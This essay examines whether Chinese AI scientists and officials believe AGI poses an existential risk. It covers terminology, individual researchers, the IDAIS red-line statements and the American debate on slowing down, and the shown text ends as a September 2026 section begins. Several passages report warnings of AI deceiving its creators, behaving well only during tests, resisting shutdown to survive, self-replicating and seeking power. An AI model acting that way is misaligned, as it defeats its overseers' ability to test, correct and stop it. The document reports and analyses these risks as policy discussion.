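# Whether Chinese AI researchers and thought leaders take existential risk from AGI seriously, and what that shows about their belief in transformative AI

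## The question, the terms and the people it concerns

China and the United States do most of the world's work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the people closest to the technology in both countries fear that it could escape human control, including several of China's best-known computer scientists. For example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI. Yet many Western analysts think China is not "AGI-pilled". The term is slang for being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is achievable and fairly near, and that strategy should be organised around it.

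These observations need not conflict, because the warnings come from professors and the analysts are usually talking about the government. In *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian tells readers who wonder how AGI-pilled China is to first settle what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. What individuals believe, what companies aim for, and what the party and government act on are separate questions, and an answer to one is often weak evidence about the others.

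### AGI and related terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. The usual Chinese term is 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng, literally "general artificial intelligence"), though older texts often use 强人工智能, "strong AI". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

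That may be too quick for government texts, because tongyong also means "general-purpose", so the phrase can describe a model with many uses and no claim to human-level ability. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this was a safe reading of Beijing's usage in 2017 but no longer is. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 called for exploring pathways toward 通用人工智能 and, in a separate sentence, for advancing general-purpose large models (通用大模型). Her reading of the plan seems right, since it would hardly need separate policies for the same thing, but it doesn't settle what the drafters mean by AGI. Many Chinese scientists think of AGI as having a body. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, for example, describes it as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

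In business, the term "AGI" can mean very little. Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", for example. The "Way to AGI" wiki, a Chinese community site that Qian examined, has drawn over two million visitors, mostly with guides to building and selling simple AI products. She counted three sources that deal explicitly with AGI among the 129 foreign ones it recommends.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. A person can expect AGI without expecting superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) shares the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". The usual argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence relies on recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If the loop increases capability very rapidly, the result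 is an intelligence explosion. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is a little loose, because some readers take it to mean an intelligence "burst".

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. People arguing about China tend to skip this category, though it may fit Beijing's thinking best. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, who says that Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries and that it is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". Leaders with those opinions could believe in transformative AI without having a settled view on AGI.

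An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's future prospects. Loss of control (失控, shikong) means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is one route to catastrophe, but Chinese speakers also apply the idea to much smaller failures. In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machine intelligence neared the human level, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he was discussing the unreliability of present-day neural networks.

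Official texts vary in the same way. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), describes a 2024 framework prepared under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Regulators' May 2026 guidelines for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Only the 2024 scenario clearly concerns the fate of humanity.

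### Anquan

Anquan (安全) causes more misunderstanding than any of these terms because it is the everyday Chinese word for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all anquan is the same"), separates the two. Safety is about harm a system causes without being attacked, through failure, weak design or foreseeable misuse. Security is about whether the system withstands threats and attackers. Zhao borrows a shorthand from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety is about the system harming its environment and security is about the environment harming the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the new English name marked a shift towards national security and crime, but both words are usually translated as anquan. Zhao wants engineers to use 安保 (anbao) for security, but accepts that laws and national standards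 have already fixed the older usage.

The problem also affects translation. In 2021 Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six co-authors published a paper whose English title is "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Logogram summarises the risks as models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an AI whose "consciousness" escapes control. None of these requires an attacker, so an English-speaking researcher would probably have written "safety" instead of "security".

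Party officials also use anquan for the security of the regime. The China Media Project reports that a 2025 CAC standard requires developers to test a chatbot with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A company must file its model with the CAC and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model in China. CSET's translators likewise say that the main purpose of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, is to stop content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power.

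So the regulator that polices chatbots for political content also guided the framework on AI that competes with humans for control, and both jobs are called anquan. Readers learn little from a promise to strengthen AI anquan unless the speaker names the hazard. When State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security on September 13, 2026, he cited the danger that advanced American models pose to China's critical infrastructure.

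### Five claims that the debate runs together

"Taking AGI seriously" can mean accepting any of these:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI is near.
3. AGI is worth building.
4. AGI is dangerous.
5. AGI is dangerous enough to slow down for.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, holds a mix of views that an analyst could quote accurately to support very different conclusions about China. Logogram, which traces his views over a decade, reports that in 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevents machines from surpassing the human brain. His forecasts for AGI have hovered around 2045, which is late by Silicon Valley standards. He thinks AGI is worth building, and has described its mission as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation, but he also finds it frightening. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on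 models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In mid-2025 he said that the right response to the risks was to build stronger shields and not to blunt the spear. That sounds like a case against slowing down, though he did not withdraw his support for the pause.

Other people combine the claims differently. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, holds that delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than chasing AGI. This is a judgement about priorities and doesn't show whether he thinks AGI is possible. Zhang Bo's remark about losing control concerned machines he considered rudimentary, so he could make it without believing in AGI. Support for slowing down also varies in degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, explains that he wants to reduce the pace of progress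 but regards a stop or pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

### Who is speaking, and what they can say

Academic scientists have the most room to speak freely. According to Logogram, shrewd people in the Chinese system avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and prominent figures sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But intellectuals have considerable freedom to comment on their own field when the leadership has not yet settled on a view, as was the case with AGI for years. Some professors may warn of catastrophe partly to join a global class of farsighted experts. Many of the statements Logogram collected, though, come from speeches given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they probably weren't meant to impress foreigners.

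Company founders and engineers know most about what the laboratories are doing and have the strongest reasons to be careful about what they say. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how they learned this caution from what happened to others. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators and then vanished from public view for years. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating the company's sale to Meta. When interviewers ask Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why he builds humanoids, he routinely answers that it makes money. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews, and some of the best recent evidence of his commitment to AGI comes from a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026. Founders can also have incentives to talk AGI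 up. Zhang Peng of Z.ai laid out his path to it shortly before his company went public.

Policy advisers convey ideas between AI laboratories and China's leaders, and many are scientists themselves. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who sits on several government advisory bodies, co-wrote a paper warning of catastrophe from self-improving AGI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He has also led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at another in April 2025. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that experts use these sessions to inform leaders, and that Xi uses them to signal a direction to industry. Because such advice has to be written in the language of policy, an adviser's public writing may be milder than their private views.

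Party and government officials speak for an institution, so their statements are poor evidence of what they privately believe. But their statements can show what the state has agreed to say, and a new phrase can matter more than a long speech. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", a statement that would be unremarkable coming from a professor.

Funding influences how all these groups describe their work. Wang writes that once Beijing marks a technology as strategic, directives, subsidies, procurement and research funds push companies and institutes in the same direction. For AI, that direction is the "AI+" programme, which spreads the technology through industry and science, and researchers with other ambitions learn to describe them in its terms. Qian's best example is the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute, whose researchers published work in September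 2025 on a system that feeds records of its agents' activity back into training. The system found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian argues that this is, by most technical readings, an attempt at recursive self-improvement. The researchers never used that phrase and wrote instead about agentic capability and the state's adoption targets, though Qian does not think they were hiding anything. Measuring Chinese ambition by counting mentions of AGI will miss work like this.

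Wang reports that censors have removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island", and that the authorities deleted posts by Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised state surveillance. Complaints about job losses and scams can circulate, especially when framed as responsible governance. Extinction is not among Wang's examples of forbidden topics. Scientists probably run little risk by raising it, since the regulator has itself published on AI that seeks power, and Huang still chairs his academy after signing a pause letter. A sustained public campaign against a national priority would be riskier, so the absence of one is weak evidence that nobody in China would support it.

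### Why Americans argue about this

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The last step of his plan was coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, answered that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China," and President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had earlier told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that the argument about China jumping ahead was "absolutely correct."

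Thompson sets out the reasoning: America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. He adds that people in the industry often defend this position just after admitting they are not experts on China.

The American argument against slowing down rests on the claim that China will not slow down either. The strength of that argument depends on which of the five beliefs China's leaders hold. If they doubt that AGI is near, an American slowdown gives away less, because China is not racing to build it. If they think AGI is near and worth building but not especially dangerous, the argument is at its strongest. If they think it is near and dangerous, the two governments share an interest that they could bargain over. Warnings from Chinese scientists matter here only to the extent that they reach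 China's leaders.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. A government could take that position even if it fully believed what its scientists say about extinction, so shared fear might not produce a deal.

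## Chinese scientists who warn of human extinction

The best-known Chinese warnings about AI come from a small group of senior people. Four work at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zhang Bo. The others are Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and Yao talks of "existential risks", but Zhou mostly worries that safety research is falling behind. Yao, Zeng and Xue also help lead China's AI safety institute.

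### Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin

Yao is a theorist of computation and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computer science. He left for the United States in 1967, worked at several American universities and joined Tsinghua in 2004. MIRI, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that in June 2025 he told an audience that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", and asked for attention to existential risks.

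Deception matters because developers check a model largely by watching how it behaves. A model that can detect a test, and has something to lose by failing it, may behave well while the test lasts, so good results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model is better at recognising tests and predicting what the testers want.

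A month later Yao told the business news outlet Yicai that AGI is arriving faster than people anticipated and that, unlike traditional algorithm design, it lacks theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A theorist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put every possible list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network, which acquires its behaviour through training. Yao built his career on proofs of this kind, so his opinion on this point deserves some weight.

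He was more guarded about the danger of machines that outsmart people. He told Yicai that "several experts" had argued that humans would struggle to control such machines, but he added no argument of his own. He also expected AI to give people everywhere a better life if they get safety governance right. He seems worried about a technology that he expects to arrive soon and would broadly welcome.

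Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, before he founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2023 he compared AI to nuclear technology and said that, if humankind had a choice, it would perhaps be best not to discover materials like uranium and radium. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a compilation of American and Chinese statements, includes the quotation. The remark was hypothetical, since humankind has already discovered these materials, and Zhang's practical advice has been to spend heavily on safety research and engineering.

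### Zeng Yi

Zeng, who runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI, has given the fullest account of how machines might destroy humanity. In July 2023 he told the Security Council, at its first meeting on AI, that the risk of extinction would be present in both the short and the long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding such reasons might take decades. By his argument, a powerful enough machine could destroy humanity without hating people, if nothing in its goals favoured human survival.

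Zeng often explains this with ants. In a March 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes, he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. He added that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. Builders who destroy an ants' nest usually have nothing against ants and simply want the land. A superintelligence that wanted land, energy or computing hardware could harm people in the same way. Zeng's own argument is moral. He asks why a superintelligence should treat humans with kindness if humans can't treat other kinds of life with kindness.

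US Senator Bernie Sanders read that remark back to Zeng on April 29, 2026, at a Capitol Hill panel that Zeng and Xue Lan joined by video. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, another panelist, had said that the way humans treat animals suggests how a superintelligence might treat people. Zeng disagreed. He thinks people could become more humane and teach AI to be "super altruistic", and he looks forward to a society that humans, AI and animals share. He told Sanders that he was not against powerful AI, only against the way companies currently design it.

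Sanders also asked how AI could slip out of human control. Zeng answered that people might hand decisions to AI, which would make it easy to lose control. They might also fail to see whether, when and how to step in, because the systems work too fast and their behaviour is hard to interpret. In the early days of language models, a person still decided whether to use each output, and Zeng thinks this safeguard is disappearing.

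He then argued that perfect safety may be impossible to prove. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can settle every mathematical question. Zeng concluded that "mathematically provably 100% safe AI may not apply" and that researchers should aim for as much safety as they can get. The theorems support this conclusion less firmly than he suggested. They rule out a general method for checking every possible program, but engineers can still prove useful things about a particular program that they designed to be checkable. His argument applies better to today's neural networks, which nobody designed to be checkable.

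Two months before the panel, Zeng had made a more direct case for caution to a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. In the excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that its abilities could amplify even a slight difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. Developers currently teach models human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn high ratings. Zeng expects this method to fail for superintelligence, probably because he expects many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions to be incomprehensible, and people can't usefully rate conduct they don't understand.

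Zeng's alternative is for AI to develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism, so that it no longer depends on rules imposed from outside. This is more a hope than a method, because nobody knows how to produce empathy in a machine, and a system capable of the deception Yao describes could fake it. More concretely, Zeng said it was "better to slow down a bit" and get safety right first than to rush for results. The state newspaper China Daily was willing to print his case for slowing down, though on its opinion page and with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

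Zeng told the Sanders panel that current AI processes information without understanding anything, and that companies encourage people to believe otherwise. He thinks this misunderstanding could lead to catastrophe even without superintelligence, because people will trust systems whose failures they can't predict. His institute's safety benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, sorts AI threats into 94 classes, and he said each has a counterpart in human society. On this view, a model that manipulates people has learned to do so from records of people manipulating each other.

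### Xue Lan

Xue is a scholar of science policy, not a computer scientist, so he has less to say about how a machine might escape. He matters because he advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

At the Sanders panel, he gave three reasons why governments have responded poorly to the threat. The risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming. The technology changes faster than governance does, which he called the pacing problem. Rivalry makes it hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together. He rejected the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race and suggested they could cooperate on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

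It is harder to tell whether Xue personally expects a catastrophe. Sanders asked whether people such as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, were exaggerating. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panelists thought such warnings were not overstated. But in Pekingnology's selection of the Chinese speakers' remarks, Zeng answers that question and Xue talks about institutions. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's own university, Tsinghua, reports that the four experts agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and "not a distant science-fiction scenario", and that current assessments may underestimate the risk.

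The two published versions of Xue's remarks differ slightly. In Pekingnology's transcript of the event, he calls AI "a transformative change that we must learn how to cope with". In Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he calls it a change that we must try our best "to learn how to embrace". The university may have worked from his prepared remarks, so the difference may not mean much. In both versions he clearly believes that AI will be transformative, whatever he thinks about extinction.

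### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Huang has thought about these questions for longer than most of his colleagues. In the 2015 article in which he argued that machines could surpass the human brain, he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." Logogram reports that he later divided the risks into sudden ones that frighten everybody at once, as the first atomic bomb did, and ones that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He put the flood of low-quality text from language models in the second group. AI scares him because it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people do. He wants society to invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but doubts that it will.

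Zhou worked for IBM in America for more than ten years, then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. He says he began thinking about AGI in 2016, though he started speaking publicly about safety more recently. His main idea is the "AI-45° Law". On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a developer that improves both equally moves along a 45-degree line. Zhou thinks safety has fallen behind capability. The idea is easy to understand but hard to apply as a rule, because nobody has units for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability.

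Zhou also wants developers to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", which means building safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. Logogram notes that he has spoken about risks from superintelligence, but it mostly describes a programme of technical research. This is better evidence that Zhou, who heads a major state-backed laboratory, takes AGI safety seriously than that he fears extinction.

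Zhang Bo has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass human intelligence, and that such machines should face restrictions. He divides the history of AI into generations. The first, built on explicit rules, was rigid, and the second, which learns from data, is hard to control or explain. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data and fixes these faults. But he also sees a conflict between intelligence and control that better engineering may not remove. People who want intelligent machines "cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, and can then do things that nobody wanted.

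Zhang warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Zeng also describes superintelligence as having its own consciousness, and Huang's co-authors listed uncontrollable consciousness as a source of risk. English-language writers on AI safety usually avoid the word, because a system that pursues goals competently could be dangerous whether or not it experiences anything. Logogram suspects that Zhang similarly means a system that has lasting goals, understands its situation and can plan. If so, they differ mostly in wording. But a reader who takes "consciousness" literally and thinks conscious machines are centuries away could easily conclude that the danger is centuries away too.

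### What they have signed together

Zeng and Huang both signed the pause letter of March 2023. Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that May, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These well-known Western appeals give little insight into Chinese thinking, since Americans wrote both and the May statement is a single sentence.

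The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more informative, because Chinese scientists helped organise the meetings and draft the texts. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants published their statement on October 31, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The full text is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded.

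The signatories saw a serious risk that future AI systems would escape human control altogether. They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, and independent audits of frontier developers. They called for red lines and wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to show regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. The signatories also called on leading companies to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

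The statement's official Chinese version makes the main claim more strongly than the English version. In English, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in Chinese they believe that it will (将). The difference may only be a translator's choice, and saying that AI will pose a risk doesn't mean that disaster will happen. But the stronger wording counts against the common suspicion that Chinese scientists are putting on a show of concern for foreigners, because the Chinese version would then probably be milder.

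Only four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's founding chairman. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists thirteen signatories from Chinese institutions and companies for the dialogue in Beijing in March 2024 and twelve for the one in Venice that September. The table shows the most prominent of them.

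| Signatory | Position listed or formerly held | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Tsinghua | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean, Tsinghua | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang HongJiang | Founding chairman, BAAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Dean, Tsinghua | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | No | Yes | Yes |
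| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, BAAI | No | Yes | No |
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive, Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No |
| Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | No | Yes | No |
| Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | No | No | Yes |

The Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted by Silicon UK. Their proposed red lines would bar AI systems from replicating or upgrading themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", according to the text quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*. The signatories also wanted to prohibit systems that seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

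The most interesting signatories are from industry. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai and one of China's leading model developers, endorsed a limit on AI that improves itself. The limit has a large exception, since it allows self-improvement that a company approves and assists. Even so, a founder would have had little reason to sign if he thought self-improving AI was a fantasy.

At Venice the scientists discussed how to prepare for emergencies and how to check whether promises are kept. They asked for funding for verification research, so that one country could trust what another country, or a company, claims about the safety of its models. The dialogue's July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which Yao, Zhou, Xue and Fu attended, focused on deception. Its statement, which Fu signed, cited evidence that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine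 their creators’ safety and control efforts". That was a stronger claim than Yao's prediction a month earlier that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with nearer dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined a warning that people with minimal technical means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. The warning mentions loss of control only as one of the challenges to come. In the full text, on Tsinghua's Chinese news page, the signatories call on governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal agreement and not only voluntary promises.

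In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the pause letter, published a statement that went further than any from the dialogues. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. Zeng told the Sanders panel that he and Xue had backed it. He argued, as he has elsewhere, that there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. Xue says little about extinction in his own words, so his support for the statement is probably the clearest sign that he is concerned. The prohibition would apply to superintelligence and not to AGI, so someone could support it and still want China to build AGI.

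Signatures are limited evidence, because each text is a compromise and a signatory may not agree with every line. The 29 Chinese signatures on the first three IDAIS statements also came from only 17 people, four of whom signed all three. Still, the documents show that a small, well-placed group has held its position for years, through several changes in the technology and in relations with Washington.

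### Before ChatGPT

Most of these warnings date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and existential risk became a fashionable subject in the West. Earlier writing in Chinese shows that Chinese scientists were borrowing heavily from Western ideas about the risk years before then, so they were not simply following the new fashion.

By 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, the idea of extinction by AI had reached ordinary Chinese readers through Western writing. In January of that year Tim Urban, an American blogger, published a long essay on the path to superintelligence. A Chinese translation appeared within weeks and spread widely on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The essay annoyed Wang Weilian, a specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought the idea popular enough to need rebutting. He wrote a reply for the China Computer Federation's magazine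 that June, asking in its title whether the theory of the singularity was science or junk. He complained that the essay had left readers wondering whether humanity could do nothing but wait to die.

In 2018 two Chinese scholars took the danger more seriously. Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the same magazine that scientists should not pursue strong AI even if it is possible. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a long essay that treats superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises the conditions Zhao proposed for safety. Humanity would need practically limitless energy, so it would not have to compete with a superintelligence for resources. Engineers would need to build a kind of bomb into AI systems to destroy any that tried to modify their own programming.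 And the world would need a new political order based on Zhao's adaptation of tianxia, "all under heaven", an ancient Chinese idea.

The energy condition concerns competition for resources, which Zeng would mention six years later. It is not very reassuring, because a system could also compete for land, materials or influence. But Zhao's political remedy was clearly not borrowed from the West.

In 2020, Fang Binxing, who directs a national laboratory for network security at Guangzhou University, wrote that if AI systems evolve to the point of defending a "right to survive", and will harm people to protect themselves, they will become autonomous systems able to fight humanity. This is a version of the familiar argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

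*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), by Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues, is the most substantial early text. It appeared in a Chinese engineering journal as part of a special topic on AI development strategy. The researchers listed sources of risk and proposed assessing what an AGI can do, what motivates it and how it behaves. They recommended that developers make models interpretable and strictly limit the AGI's basic values during research. During use, developers should prevent harm caused by people, select the system's motives and give it human values. The researchers also wanted China to train specialists and cooperate with other countries.

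Much of this thinking comes from abroad. "Motivation selection" is a term from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. One chapter of that book asks whether the default outcome is doom, and Wasil and Durgin quote Peking University computer scientists, very probably the same team, as writing that after an intelligence explosion "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Logogram finds that the paper's three sources of risk roughly match categories that Western researchers were already using. Huang also drew on other Western sources, and endorsed the Chinese translation of Russell's book on AI and control.

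Logogram is unimpressed by the paper's reasoning. The researchers suggest that evolutionary algorithms could give AGI human values, then say in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that the only real way is to emulate a whole human brain. They also use "consciousness" to mean a helpful ability to learn in one place and a dangerous tendency to evade control in another. These criticisms of the proposed solutions are fair, but they do not show that the worry was insincere, and confused early papers on AGI safety were also written outside China.

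Not every early writer thought AI itself was the danger. Yuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021) argued from Marx's historical materialism that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people apply it, which depends on how a society organises production. On that account, the danger comes from a bad economic system.

The concern was partly imported, as most ideas in computer science are in any country, but the evidence suggests that Chinese scientists were not merely repeating it for foreigners after 2022. Huang, Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang wrote about it in Chinese, for Chinese readers, when the subject offered little prestige. The evidence of early interest is weaker for Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, whose best-known statements all date from 2023 or later.

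### An early comparison with American statements

Akash Wasil of Georgetown University and Tim Durgin, an independent researcher, were among the first to try to compare Chinese and American statements. They searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more search terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to academics at leading institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

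Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both China and the United States worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. They described the Chinese scholars who spoke of existential risk as an "influential minority." They found no American counterpart to China's rules on political content, but the Chinese standard containing those rules also included a warning to providers to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute at the time, but it launched one in February 2025.

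The study was useful in 2024, when many Americans assumed that nobody in China discussed such risks, but it doesn't show how common the concern was. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they were open about not trying to describe the debate over whether those risks are likely. A search like this will find worried experts in any country, even if most of their colleagues think they are wrong. The examples also come from different kinds of people in each country. For the United States, Wasil and Durgin concentrated on policymakers and testimony to Congress, so their examples include senators and a congressman. The Chinese examples about catastrophe come mainly from professors.

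## Chinese voices who think the danger is exaggerated or manageable

Wasil and Durgin looked for worried experts, so their study has little on Chinese people who disagree. Many people in China find talk of AI doom unconvincing. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chip company Nvidia, went further and told a conference in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about it, according to IT Home's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) ("Huawei's Eric Xu responds to American peers' call to slow AI development"). His claim is false as stated, since Zeng Yi had talked about it in China Daily that same year.

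Some Chinese researchers and thought leaders think the extinction scenario is fantasy. Others think the government could stop a rogue system, that Chinese models are still too weak to be dangerous, or that Americans are using the warnings to hold China back. Someone who holds either of the last two opinions may well accept that the danger is real.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". Sing Tao Daily's *AI會如何毀滅人類？* (2026) ("How would AI destroy humanity?") reports his warning that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade.

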